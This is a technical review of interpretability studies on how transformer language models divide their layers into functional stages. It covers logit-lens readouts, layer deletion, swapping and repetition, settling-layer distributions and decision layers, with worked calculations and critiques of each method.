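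To place the first boundary, they calculate the second difference, which measures whether the curve's growth is speeding up or slowing down:

Δ²gᵏ = gᵏ⁺¹ − 2gᵏ + gᵏ⁻¹

The boundary is the first layer where this changes sign. For Llama on English and Chinese versions of ProofWriter, a set of logic problems, the similarities start at 0.582, 0.640, 0.745, 0.772, 0.768 and 0.780, counting from layer 0. The first two second differences are

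Δ²g¹ = 0.745 − 2(0.640) + 0.582 = 0.047

Δ²g² = 0.772 − 2(0.745) + 0.640 = −0.078

so the boundary is at layer 2. The rule gave layer 2 of 32 for most of Llama's tasks and languages. For Qwen2, the researchers use layer 3 of 28.

This rule finds where growth starts to slow, which can be well before it stops. In the Llama example, the similarity continues to rise, with small reversals, to 0.851 at layer 12. The rule is also sensitive to small errors. If the value at layer 1 were 0.665 instead of 0.640, the first sign change would move to layer 4. Consistent results across tasks make random error less worrying, but the researchers suspect that differences in how the languages split into tokens affect the earliest values.

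The later boundary, where textualization begins, is the end of the "idle" reasoning layers, whose states barely differ from those of the layer before (cosine similarity above 0.94). This puts the boundary at layer 30 in Llama. The researchers chose the 0.94 threshold after seeing the curves. On three of the four datasets, no layers in Qwen2 exceed the threshold, so the rule gives no later boundary, although the researchers use layer 26.

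They then used the segments to choose which layers to fine-tune. To find the segment that mattered most for a task, they stored each segment's weights at low precision and measured the loss in accuracy, then did the reverse, keeping only that segment at high precision. Training only the chosen segment beat training every layer in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset, and took 11.4% less time on average. Most of the gains were small, but two exceeded six percentage points. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen2 did best without fine-tuning, scoring 78.9% compared with 75.8% after training the chosen segment.

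The results from training each of Llama's segments separately say more about whether the segments differ:

| Layers trained | ProofWriter accuracy | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 50.0% |
| Conceptualization (first 2) | 37.3% | 74.0% |
| Active reasoning (next 18 or 20) | 57.7% | 67.9% |
| Idle reasoning (next 10 or 8) | 48.1% | 65.2% |
| Textualization (last 2) | 46.4% | 56.5% |
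| All | 56.1% | 67.8% |

Most of these comparisons are hard to interpret because the segments differ in size, but the first and last segments both have two layers. Training the first worked far better than training the last for GSM8K and clearly worse for ProofWriter, so it isn't simply that one pair of layers is easier to train. This is evidence that the two ends of the model differ, but a cut at layer 4 or 5 might have worked as well as the one at layer 2. Shao and colleagues also note that they tested only two fairly small models.

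### Blending two countries

The ambiguous-input experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* is the most direct check on the boundary near layer 38, on that paper's scale of 0 to 100. Gurnee and colleagues took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", followed by a country, and replaced the country's embedding (the vector that enters the first layer) with a blend of two:

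(1 − α)e_B + αe_A

The input is country B at α = 0, an even mixture of the two countries at α = 0.5, and country A at α = 1. The experiment used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, increased α from 0 to 1, and recorded the blended token's state at every sampled layer.

They then measured where each state lies between the states for the two pure inputs. If these are h_B and h_A, the projection share of a state h is

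s = (h − h_B) · (h_A − h_B) / ‖h_A − h_B‖²

The share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. For example, if h_B is (0, 0) and h_A is (4, 2), the state (1, 0.5) has a share of (4 + 1)/20 = 0.25. The calculation doesn't use a lens, an unembedding matrix or a list of words.

In early layers, the share followed α smoothly. From about layer 38 onward, it stayed near 0 or 1 and switched between them over a small range of α. An average of 0.5 could mean either that every state was halfway between the countries or that half of them were at each end. To distinguish these, Gurnee and colleagues chose the most ambiguous α for each pair and looked at individual sentences. At early layers, most shares were near 0.5. By the middle of the band from 38 to 92, they had split into two groups, one near each country.

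This supports the lens-based boundary because, if the J-lens simply failed in the first third of the model, there would be no reason for the states' response to a blend to change near the layer where the lens starts to work. The J-lens readouts began to show the country after only a few layers for unblended inputs, but only by about layer 38 for the most ambiguous blends. The early layers are therefore at least partly readable, and the change at layer 38 involves selecting between interpretations as well as making them readable.

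The change is more gradual than the main result suggests. Gurnee and colleagues also measured the transition width, which is how far α must move for the share to go from 10% to 90%. If the share equalled α, the width would be 0.8. The width fell steeply between about layers 21 and 42, a range that covers six of the 25 sampled layers, so layer 38 is near the end of the change. The width fell somewhat earlier for the part of the state along the two countries' J-lens vectors than for the rest.

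A gradual change of this kind doesn't need a special layer. Suppose that every layer in a stretch makes the same small adjustment, turning a share s into 3s² − 2s³, which pushes values away from the middle. A width of 0.8 would shrink to about 0.61, 0.43, 0.30 and 0.20 after one, two, three and four layers. The response would soon look like a switch, even though every layer did the same thing. However, the widths are flat before layer 21, which suggests that something starts around there, earlier than the J-lens boundary.

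Earlier work had found similar jumps by changing states inside the model. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took pairs of prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" in place of "very". They replaced the last token's state after the first layer with a blend of the states from the two prompts, then measured how far the final state moved. For dissimilar prompts, as the blend shifted from one state to the other, the output hardly changed, then jumped, then hardly changed again. They call the flat stretches on either side of the jump stable regions. These regions are in the space of possible states rather than across layers, so they don't directly give a boundary in depth.

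Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps were sharper in larger models and after more training. Models with random weights responded almost linearly, so the effect is learned. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma. When they blended after layer 7 in the 28-layer Qwen2-1.5B, the jump remained but was smoother. This is consistent with sharpening that builds up over many layers, since a later blend passes through fewer of them.

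Stable regions make the result from Gurnee and colleagues more believable, because they show that transformers often settle an artificial blend one way or the other. They also offer a less interesting explanation for it. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) lists several possible causes of the flat parts, including active error correction, learned robustness to small changes, and a tendency to move unusual states back toward the kinds the model normally produces. No real text contains a blend of two countries' embeddings, so the switch could be the model correcting an unusual input rather than resolving an ambiguity it would meet in practice.

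The experiment looked for an abrupt change because the neuronal version of global workspace theory predicts an all-or-none shift when information enters the workspace. Other predictions based on the same idea have had less support. *The Ignition Index* (Rahbar, 2026) fitted S-shaped curves to the accuracy of classifiers at each layer, but did not find the expected increases in steepness with model size and input strength.

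The experiment also covers only one task, identifying a country, and only at the country's own token. It doesn't show when the model determines the grammar of a sentence, the topic of a passage or the next step of a calculation, each of which could happen at a different depth. Later tokens that use the country's name might also identify the country at a different depth than the name's own token does. A useful extension would test ordinary ambiguous words, such as "bank" in a sentence that fits both a river and a lender, and record the states at the words that follow. If those states also split into two groups near layer 38, the boundary would be much harder to attribute to country names or to the blending.

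## Deleting, swapping and repeating layers

Readouts and statistics describe a model that is running normally. Deleting, swapping or repeating layers tests whether the differences they show between layers affect the model's behavior. The strongest evidence that regions have different functions is that disrupting them causes different kinds of damage, not just different amounts, since disrupting one layer can do more harm simply because that layer does more of the same work.

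### Deletion and swapping in GPT-2 and Pythia

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested every layer of four sizes of GPT-2 and four of Pythia, with 12 to 48 layers per model. To delete a layer, they let the residual stream skip it, so neither its attention block nor its MLP added anything. To swap two neighbouring layers, they ran the later one first. They compared each altered model's predictions with the intact model's on a million tokens of varied text.

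The altered models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining. Accuracy here means how often an altered model's top token matches the intact model's, whether or not that token is correct. The range must exclude the first layer, because deleting or moving it ruined the predictions and spread the probability over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia, but GPT-2 kept most of its predictions. The middle layers were robust in both families, and swapping two of them did less harm than deleting one. In 2023, Belrose and colleagues had similarly found that deleting any layer except the first barely raised perplexity.

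GPT-2 was more robust than Pythia, possibly because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, or because each of its layers has fewer parameters. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

Deletion and swapping alone therefore show a fragile first layer, robust middle layers and, in some models, fragile final layers. Even the first layer's fragility may be weak evidence of its function. Lad and colleagues suggest that this layer acts as an extension of the embedding. Without it, every later layer receives input unlike anything it received in training.

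### The evidence for four stages

Lad and colleagues proposed the four-phase scheme mentioned earlier. They call the phases stages: detokenization, feature engineering, prediction ensembling and residual sharpening. Most of the evidence for the scheme comes from other measurements, which differ from stage to stage.

To test for detokenization, which means joining word fragments and names into units, Lad and colleagues measured how much attention each layer gives to the previous five tokens. This attention was highest in early layers, where attention outputs are also largest relative to MLP outputs. In Pythia 2.8B, one head in layer 2 appears to assemble long words. At the end of a four-token word, it attends most to the word's first token. These results are good evidence that early layers combine nearby tokens, but not that later layers stop doing so. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) point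 out in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* that the share of attention on the previous five tokens could also fall because later heads attend to tokens further back or to more tokens.

The case for a feature engineering stage relies heavily on earlier studies that used probes and patching to find facts, sentiment and other content in the early to middle layers. Lad and colleagues add that logit lens readouts make little progress toward the final prediction in this range. They also trained a probe to identify which sense of a word the context calls for, and its accuracy rose gradually to a peak around the middle layers. Feature building would produce a gradual rise like this, but the rise doesn't show where the stage begins.

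Prediction ensembling starts about halfway through the model. Lad and colleagues classified MLP neurons by applying direct logit attribution to their output vectors. "Prediction" neurons strongly raise the scores of a few tokens, and "suppression" neurons strongly lower them. Prediction neurons appear around the midpoint and are most common about 85% of the way through the model. As they become common, the KL divergence between the logit lens readout and the final output starts to fall faster.

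The name "ensembling" reflects the idea that the model combines many neurons to predict the next token. To test this, Lad and colleagues trained classifiers on neuron activations to predict whether the next token would end in "ing". Classifiers trained on groups of neurons did better than those trained on single neurons, and sometimes better than the model itself. However, a classifier usually improves with more inputs, so this doesn't show that the model combines the neurons in the same way.

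Residual sharpening covers the last few layers, where suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons and MLP outputs have the largest norms. Lad and colleagues interpret this stage as removing features that are no longer needed, though they also suggest that the neurons may calibrate the model's confidence. In some Pythia models the entropy of the readout rises at the end, which fits calibration better than sharpening.

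The evidence for the last two stages is less varied than it seems, because the neuron labels and the readouts both depend on the unembedding matrix and so share the logit lens's weakness in early layers. In one measurement that avoids this problem, Lad and colleagues swapped neighbouring layers and measured the similarity between what each layer added and what it and its neighbours normally add. These similarities also changed markedly about halfway through the model. They describe the boundaries between stages as fuzzy and say that stages can overlap.

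### Whether later layers compute anything new

Csordás and colleagues found a change near the same depth by a different intervention, mostly in Llama 3.1 70B on ten school mathematics questions. They skipped one layer and measured how much each later layer's contribution changed:

‖Δₗ − Δ′ₗ‖ / ‖Δₗ‖

where Δₗ is what layer l normally adds to the stream and Δ′ₗ is what it adds after the skip. If a layer normally adds (3, 4) but adds (3, 2) after the skip, the change is 2/5 = 0.4.

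Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed what many later layers added to the residual stream. Skipping one in the second half had much less effect on later layers, although it affected the output about as much. When they skipped layers only at earlier token positions, skipping those in the second half had almost no effect on later positions, except for a few layers at the very top.

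This is the clearest evidence so far that early and late layers do different kinds of work. Early layers produce results that other layers and positions use, while later layers mainly adjust the prediction at their own position. Part of the difference is unavoidable, because a late layer has few attention blocks above it to carry its results to later positions. But that would make a layer's effect on later positions decline steadily toward the output, rather than drop sharply in the middle.

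At the same point as the drop, the vectors that layers add become shorter relative to the stream, especially those from attention. They also begin to point in the same direction as the stream, after pointing against it for much of the first half. *When Attention Collapses* reports that attention in deeper layers of many models degenerates into nearly the same pattern at every position, which fits Lad and colleagues' shift from attention to MLPs.

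Csordás and colleagues tested whether models use more layers on harder problems by calculating a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect on later positions. If layers 10, 20 and 30 have effects of 3, 2 and 1, the score is (30 + 40 + 30)/6 ≈ 16.7. The score didn't rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of steps in multi-hop questions. They used only 20 examples at each level, so they could have missed a small increase.

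They also trained linear maps to predict the states of Qwen2.5-14B from those of the 1.5-billion-parameter version. They found that layers at the same relative depth matched best, and concluded that the larger model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers. The matching is reasonable evidence that the order of processing is similar, but weaker evidence that the larger model computes nothing new, since a map can predict most of a state and miss a small part that matters.

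Some models rely less heavily on the first half of their layers. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *From Growing to Looping*, studied models that reuse one block of layers several times, and models that start shallow and grow during training by duplicating middle layers. In both, the later layers changed the prediction more than those in an ordinary model of the same depth.

### CircuitProbe and repeated blocks

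Another test for regions is to repeat layers instead of deleting them. If a run of layers carries out a complete step of reasoning, running it twice might improve the answer, while repeating only part of it should not. *LLM Neuroanatomy* (Ng, 2026) describes reaching first place on a public leaderboard in 2024 by repeating seven middle layers of Qwen2-72B. Ng's forum summary, *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs* (dnhkng, 2026), adds that repeating one layer did nothing and repeating too many did harm. Ng infers that training forms circuits that work only when whole. A simpler possibility is that one extra layer changes the hidden state too little, and twenty push it too far from its usual range.

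Finding a useful block by trial takes hours of GPU time. *CircuitProbe* (Panuganti, 2026) predicts its location from the activations on as few as ten texts. The method measures how far each layer moves the state, ‖hₗ − hₗ₋₁‖, and then how much this distance changes from one layer to the next. If the first six distances are 40, 3, 20, 6, 6.5 and 6.2, the differences between neighbours are 37, 17, 14, 0.5 and 0.3, so the distance settles at the fourth layer. Panuganti calls a block that begins at such a point a stability circuit. These blocks lie at roughly 10–25% of the model's depth.

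The other kind, the magnitude circuit, lies in roughly the last 15% of layers. It scores highly if its layers change the state by an unusually large amount, turn it in a new direction and vary a lot between texts. CircuitProbe rescales both scores to run from 0 to 1 and ranks each block by its higher score.

Panuganti found both kinds of block in all nine models tested. However, some block always ranks highest on each score, so finding these blocks doesn't show that they do anything special. Only repeating them can show that. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, repeating three early layers raised the score on a reasoning test from 29.4% to 70.6%. In Phi-4, the best block known from an earlier search ranked sixth of 114 candidates on the stability score.

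The reasoning tests seem to have used only 17 questions, since the reported percentages are all multiples of one seventeenth. In Qwen2.5-7B, a block that "dropped reasoning to 94.1%" would then have lost one answer. Panuganti also says that moving a block by a single layer removes the benefit, but the new searches moved it five layers at a time. The predictions are also inconsistent. For Qwen2.5-7B, the list of predicted blocks has the stability circuit starting at layer 6, but the test of the "top prediction" repeats a block starting at layer 3.

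A broader test used 250 questions:

| Model | Original | With repeated block | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 40.0% | 42.4% | +6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 60.4% | +1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.2% | 54.0% | +12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4% | 48.8% | −4 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 16.4% | 26.4% | +25 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 52.8% | 47.2% | −14 |

Panuganti concludes that repetition helps small models and slightly harms those with 7 billion parameters or more. If the two runs of each model are treated as independent samples, only TinyLlama's change is clearly larger than chance would explain. Comparing the runs question by question would detect smaller changes.

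### Other tests of repetition

Independent results are mixed. *Duplicate 3 layers in a 24B LLM, logical deduction .22→.76. No training* reports that repeating layers 12–14 of Devstral-24B raised its score on 50 logical deduction questions from 22% to 76%. Searching many blocks can produce gains by luck, but luck is unlikely to explain one this large. If repeating a block randomly changed whether 10 of the 50 answers were right, the best of 110 blocks would gain about eight correct answers, and Devstral gained 27. However, 22% is a low starting score for a model of this size, and the repetition may have fixed the format of its answers rather than improved its reasoning.

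In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) searched for combinations of skipped and repeated layers in six models. When the prompt already specified the answer format, applying one combination to every question gave a clear gain only in Qwen3-32B, where it made the model answer before a 50-token limit cut it off. When a question counted as solved if any of 100 combinations got it right, 72% were solved on average, compared with 28% for the intact models.

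Their first experiment, which tests boundaries more directly, skipped or repeated every possible run of consecutive layers in the 36-layer Qwen3-8B. Accuracy collapsed when a run included layers from both sides of layer 6, while skipping layers after layer 25 had little effect on accuracy. Token distributions decoded from each layer also changed at these two depths. This agreement supports both boundaries, though the experiment covered only one model and one set of multiple-choice questions. Repeating layers 18–22 improved accuracy the most, but this block is in neither of the regions that CircuitProbe predicts for this model. The gain should also be interpreted cautiously, because Westerhoff and colleagues found that combinations tuned on the same benchmark had learned the position of the correct option.

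Kapl and colleagues found that repeating four middle layers rarely helped an ordinary model with 1.7 billion parameters, but in models grown by duplicating layers, it as much as doubled accuracy on a word-copying task. The benefit may therefore depend on whether training has already made neighbouring blocks similar. *Layer Duplication in LLMs* (Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar, 2025) reports frequent gains from repeating only the attention blocks of the first layers, so repetition can help without involving whole layers or the middle of the model.

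### Why the damage is hard to interpret

Deleting or repeating a layer gives the layers above it inputs that did not occur in training. Any resulting harm may come from these unfamiliar inputs rather than from losing what the layer does. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (Lys, Gripon and colleagues, 2026) shows this effect in Gemma 2 2B. Running a block of layers three times lowered accuracy on a pronoun-resolution test, whichever block was chosen. Averaging the repeated states with the original one removed the harm for the best block, layers 10–13, where accuracy rose from 68.75% to 69.53%, a gain within the margin of error.

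Residual connections can hide the damage from deleting a layer, since what the other layers wrote still reaches the output and may make up for the missing part. *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* reports that removing half of the attention blocks in LLaMA-3-70B lowered performance by only 1.8%, while removing MLP blocks made it collapse. Deleting a whole layer removes both kinds of block, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. The same study found redundant attention in models with random weights, so robustness to deletion isn't always a result of training.

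Robustness to swapping shows that neighbouring layers depend little on each other's output, not that they do the same job. Suppose the state is a single number, h = 1, and one layer adds 0.1h and the next adds 0.1h². In the normal order, the state goes from 1 to 1.1 to 1.221. In the reverse order, it ends at 1.21, an error of 0.011. Deleting the first layer leaves 1.1, an error of 0.121, which is 11 times larger. Swapping has little effect here, even though the layers do different things, because each makes a small change and so barely alters the other's input.

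Lad and colleagues found the middle layers robust to swaps of neighbouring layers, which counts against sharp boundaries and suits a gradual change better. If layer 20 needed a format that only layer 19 produced, swapping them should do far more harm than swapping 18 and 19. The test can detect dependence on order, since Kapl and colleagues found that swapping a single layer badly damaged a model built by running the same four layers six times. But no swap of neighbours would disrupt a boundary spread over several layers, so these swaps can't rule one out.

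### A minimal protocol

The size of a layer's update relative to the stream is easy to overlook. A layer that adds a vector of length 5 to a stream of length 10 changes it by half, while one that adds a vector of length 10 to a stream of length 100 changes it by a tenth. Deleting the first will probably do more harm, regardless of what the two layers do. Lys and colleagues controlled for this by replacing the effect of repetition with random noise of the same size. The noise did worse than their simplest averaging method in 14 of 17 comparisons, although most of the differences were small.

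Random noise is a lenient control, since models often absorb small random changes. A stricter one replaces what a layer adds with what it added on an unrelated prompt, rescaled to the same length. This removes the information about the current prompt but keeps the vector realistic. A basic test of a proposed boundary could then run as follows:

1. Choose the boundary in advance, along with two tasks that should depend on different sides of it. Score both by the probability of the correct answer, so that formatting faults don't count as lost ability.
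2. Delete every run of, say, four consecutive layers, including runs that cross the boundary. Keeping the length fixed makes the results comparable.
3. Repeat each deletion with the layers' average contribution left in place. If the harm disappears, the later layers needed only a constant.
4. At the same layers, add random noise and substitute contributions from unrelated prompts, both matched in length to what the deletion removed. Report the size of each change relative to the stream.
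5. Compare the harm to the two tasks on either side of the boundary, then do the same for boundaries placed at other depths. Use new questions for any block chosen because it scored well.

Suppose deleting layers 5–8 lowers the score by 30 points on the first task and 6 on the second, while deleting layers 25–28 lowers it by 7 and 28. If the matched controls lower scores by about 5 points everywhere, the two groups of layers probably have different functions. The results support the proposed boundary only if they show that the pattern reverses near it, rather than fitting a reversal anywhere between layers 8 and 25 equally well.

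## How boundaries move with the input

Layer maps usually give one boundary for a whole model, which researchers find by averaging over many prompts and token positions. The boundary often falls at different depths for different prompts and positions, and averaging can hide this variation. The averaged boundary is a good guide to a single prompt only if the depth is about the same for most prompts and positions.

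### The averaging error

Suppose a 40-layer model predicts 1,000 tokens. For half of them, the top token in the readout first matches the final prediction at layer 10 and keeps matching it in every later layer. The other half settle in the same way at layer 30. Average agreement with the final prediction is then 0 through layer 9, 0.5 from layer 10 to layer 29, and 1 from layer 30 onward. The average curve has two steps, although each token's own curve has only one. A fit with two breakpoints would match the average curve perfectly and divide the model into three regions. The mean settling layer is 20, although no token settles there.

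Resampling the documents doesn't reveal the error, because nearly every resample contains both groups, so the steps appear at the same two layers. Averaging can also make abrupt changes look gradual. If each token settled abruptly at a single layer, and those layers were spread evenly from 11 to 30, the average would rise by 0.05 per layer, as it would in a slow transition.

Plotting the distribution of the tokens' settling layers solves this problem. In the example, the plot would have spikes at layers 10 and 30. With a real plateau, the individual values at layer 20 would all be near 0.5, as they were for the blended countries in early layers.

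Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, measured such distributions with the logit lens in six open models. The settling layer of the token at position t is

ℓ*ₜ = the smallest ℓ for which the top token at every layer from ℓ upward is the final top token.

The share of tokens that settled in the top quarter of the layers ranged from 33% in Llama-3.1-8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20B. In five of the six models, the mean settling depth was below the median because a few tokens settled very early. The differences between models are hard to interpret because each model was tested on its own output from nine prompts. In one run, Llama-3.1-8B repeated itself in a loop and used only 45 distinct tokens out of 2,048. Tokens in a loop are easy to predict, which may be why so many of them settled early. Running every model on the same text would remove this problem.

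*Darkness Visible* (2026) gives a distribution for 204,800 tokens in a 12-layer model, using the tuned lens. It records the first layer at which the correct next token ranks first:

| Where the correct token first ranks first | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Embedding or layer 0 | 9.7% |
| Layers 1–4 | 5.3% |
| Layers 5–11 | 31.9% |
| Never | 53.0% |

Grouped by the layer at which they first reach the top rank, tokens form an early group and a larger late group, with few in between. "Lincoln" after "Abraham" is in the early group, while "second", in a prompt about the speed of light, ranks first only at the last layer. The average accuracy curve doesn't show these groups, only a slow rise followed by a faster one.

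### Token type

Part of this spread depends on the kind of word the model is about to produce. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) describe prediction as "guess-then-refine" in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*. On their account, early layers predict common words because they have little context, and later layers replace these guesses with words that fit the context.

One study applied the tuned lens to four models and grouped the top token at each layer by its frequency in Wikipedia. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of the top predictions, compared with about a third at the output. Later layers replaced about 80% of these early predictions. When the first layer's top token was rare, they replaced it almost every time.

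Gupta and colleagues then recorded the average layer at which the model's eventual prediction first ranked first. Both models below have 32 layers:

| Predicted token | Pythia-6.9B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner, such as "the" | About 5 | About 5 |
| Noun, verb or adjective | About 20 | About 20 |
| One-token answer to a factual question | 15 | 20 |
| First token of a longer factual answer | 25 | 25 |

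The gap between determiners and content words is about 15 layers, or 47% of the model's depth. Position within an answer matters too. For three-token answers in Pythia, the first, second and third tokens reached the top rank at about layers 27, 20 and 12, respectively. This makes sense for an answer such as "New York City", where the earlier words make the last one easy to guess.

The lens may exaggerate these differences. Under the plain logit lens, rare tokens dominate the early layers instead. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens failing in those layers, which is plausible, but the tuned lens's constant term can favour common words whatever the prompt. If a lens shows "the" by default, it will be right from the first layer whenever the model ends up predicting "the", even if the model has not yet computed that prediction. Gupta and colleagues also ran a second analysis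 that required the token to stay on top, but this doesn't help, because a default that is already correct can stay on top through every layer.

They tested for bias by retraining the lens with the weight of "the" in the training objective cut by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most common early prediction, so its frequency in training is an unlikely explanation, at least for that word. They also found that the lens's average probabilities match those of the final output, but this doesn't rule out a fixed default, and neither does Belrose and colleagues' skew test. A better baseline would apply each layer's lens to the average state at that layer and count how often that fixed guess is correct for each type of word. Only accuracy above that baseline would show that the model had used the prompt.

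### Difficulty

If harder problems need more steps, their answers might appear at deeper layers. Csordás and colleagues found no such effect, but they averaged over all the tokens of each answer, which could hide a change in only a few tokens. For example, if difficulty moved one token of a 50-token answer by eight layers, the average would move by only 0.16 of a layer.

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* avoids this by using questions with one-token answers. Each question gives a chain of family relations in a short story. For example, Michael has a son, John, who has a sister, Elizabeth, and the model completes a sentence about how Elizabeth is related to Michael. The chains range from two to ten relations, with 100 stories of each length. The researchers tested models of up to 14 billion parameters from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama families.

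The study measured depth in two ways. The logit lens showed the layer at which the answer became readable at the last position. The second measure changed one relation in the story, then restored the original state at a single layer and position. If restoring the last position's state brings back the original answer, information about that relation has already reached the last position. If restoring the state at the changed word brings back the answer, later positions still depend on that word's state.

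They also fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task, either by changing every weight or by adding small trained matrices to the attention blocks (a method called LoRA). The two measures did not always agree:

| Models | Do answers to longer stories become readable later? | Do longer stories use more layers to combine information? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | In some of the larger models | Generally yes |
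| Fine-tuned with LoRA | No | Yes |
| Fully fine-tuned | Yes, especially in larger models | Yes, and over much more of the depth |

The researchers call the evidence for adaptive depth in pretrained models limited. In longer stories, information left the changed word at earlier layers. It also reached the last position earlier on average, but not in stories with a wider variety of relations. Each patching result came from at most about 30 stories. Fully fine-tuned models showed the clearest evidence of adaptive depth, but they lost their general language ability and did worse on stories longer than those in training.

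When one task is harder than another, comparing the layers at which their accuracy curves pass a fixed threshold can be misleading. Suppose accuracy on easy and hard stories rises steadily from zero at layer 20 to 90% on the easy ones and 30% on the hard ones at layer 30. The easy curve passes 15% before layer 22 and the hard one at layer 25, although both rise over the same layers. Measuring where each curve reaches half of its own maximum gives layer 25 for both.

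Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, studied longer answers from reasoning models, which write out their working. They count a token as settled once its readout is close enough to the final output, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence. In their example, words such as "and" and "is" settled early, while final answers and the tokens after "+" or "=" settled late. The number "13" settled earlier after its first appearance, so the same token can settle at different depths.

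Unlike Hu's definition, theirs keeps a token settled even if its readout later moves away. With a threshold of 0.5 and divergences of 0.8, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.3 at four successive layers, a token settles at the second layer. If the divergence had to stay below the threshold, the token would settle at the fourth.

Chen and colleagues found that responses with more tokens settling in roughly the last 15% of layers tended to be more accurate, with an average correlation of 0.69. Each correlation used the averages of five groups of responses, which removes most of the variation between individual responses. The direction is also the opposite of what we would expect if hard questions simply made tokens settle later. The mix of words may also contribute. If 10% of function words and 50% of other tokens settle late, the late share is 26% in a response that is 60% function words and 34% in one that is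 40% function words, even though each type of token settles late at the same rate in both.

### The hard decision layer

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, argue that in multiple-choice questions a model commits to its answer at a fixed layer. They used the logit lens to rank the four option letters at each layer and averaged the rank of the option the model eventually chose over 100 questions. The hard decision layer is the one where this average rank improves most:

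| Model | Layers | QASC | MMLU-Pro | CommonsenseQA | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 23 |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 40 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 33 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The decision layer is the same for all four sets of questions in two models, but moves by one layer in Granite and by five in Llama. In tests on Qwen and Llama with QASC, it also stayed the same whether there were three, four or five options and whether the labels were letters, Arabic numerals or Roman numerals, although the size of the change varied. With letters, Qwen's accuracy rose from 70% at the decision layer to 72% at the output. With Roman numerals, it rose from 57% to 77%, so more of the answers changed after the supposed commitment.

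The definition uses an average, so it is open to the averaging error, but the published ranks help show where this matters. In Qwen on QASC, the average rank of the final choice went from 2.31 just before layer 25 to 1.04 at that layer. At an average of 1.04, at most four of the 100 questions still had a different option on top, so the step reflects most individual questions. In Llama on MMLU-Pro, the average rank at layer 18 was 1.97. Since the worst possible rank is 4, at least 32 questions still had a different option on top, and the decision was not yet final for them at that layer.

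A mixture of questions could also explain Llama's jump from layer 18 to layer 23. If some questions settle at layer 18 and others at layer 23, the rule picks the layer with the larger step. Changing the mix from 55:45 to 45:55 could then move the "decision layer" by five layers without changing where any question settles. Noise is another possibility, since Llama's final accuracy on SuperGPQA was 32%, not clearly better than the 25% expected by chance. After fine-tuning, its accuracy rose to 40% and the decision layer was 18 again. A histogram of the settling layers would distinguish between these explanations.

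### Context length and the position of evidence

Kongmanee (2025) used the logit lens on GPT-2 to test whether prompt length and the position of the relevant information affect the layer at which an answer appears. The model answered questions from several documents, only some of which were relevant. Kongmanee measured the gap between the first layer that gave the correct token and the layer from which the prediction stayed correct. As the relevant information moved from the start of the prompt to the end, this gap widened and then narrowed.

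The experiment is mainly of historical interest because GPT-2 is small and handles only short contexts, and the results came from ten runs. The gap is still a useful measure because it distinguishes an answer that appears once and stays from one that comes and goes. A study of current models would need to vary context length and the relevant document's position separately, since adding documents before the relevant one changes both.

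### Correct answers that disappear

The logit lens can show an answer at one layer that later layers replace with a different one. In *Darkness Visible*, the correct token ranked first at some layer for 47% of tokens, but at the output for only 39%. For the other 8% of tokens, the correct token ranked first at an earlier layer but not at the output. Some of these early successes may have been default predictions that happened to be correct.

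*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* looks for this kind of reversal in questions such as how many times "p" occurs in "apple". The correct counts were 1, 2 or 3, and most models did little better than chance. Yet linear classifiers trained on the state at the word's last token predicted the correct count with over 80% accuracy at most layers, whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. Accuracy was lower at the position where the model gives its answer, at least in Qwen2.5-3B, so some information had been lost between the two positions.

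The researchers then used the logit lens to measure the gap in probability between the model's wrong answer and the correct one. The final layer widened this gap by about 30 percentage points in Qwen2.5-3B, which nearly always answered "1", and by 7 in LLaMA-3.2-3B, whose answers were close to random. They traced most of the effect to the last two layers in Qwen and to the final MLP in LLaMA.

The lens result is weaker evidence of suppression than it seems, because it includes only questions the models got wrong. Suppose a model gives the three counts equal probability until the last layer, which then favours one at random. Among the wrong answers, the gap would always widen at the last layer, even though nothing there acts specifically against the correct answer. Activation patching gives some independent support for suppression. In Qwen, restoring one final-layer attention head's output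 from a prompt with the correct count made the correct answer less likely. Comparing the same layers on questions the model answered correctly would be a stronger test.

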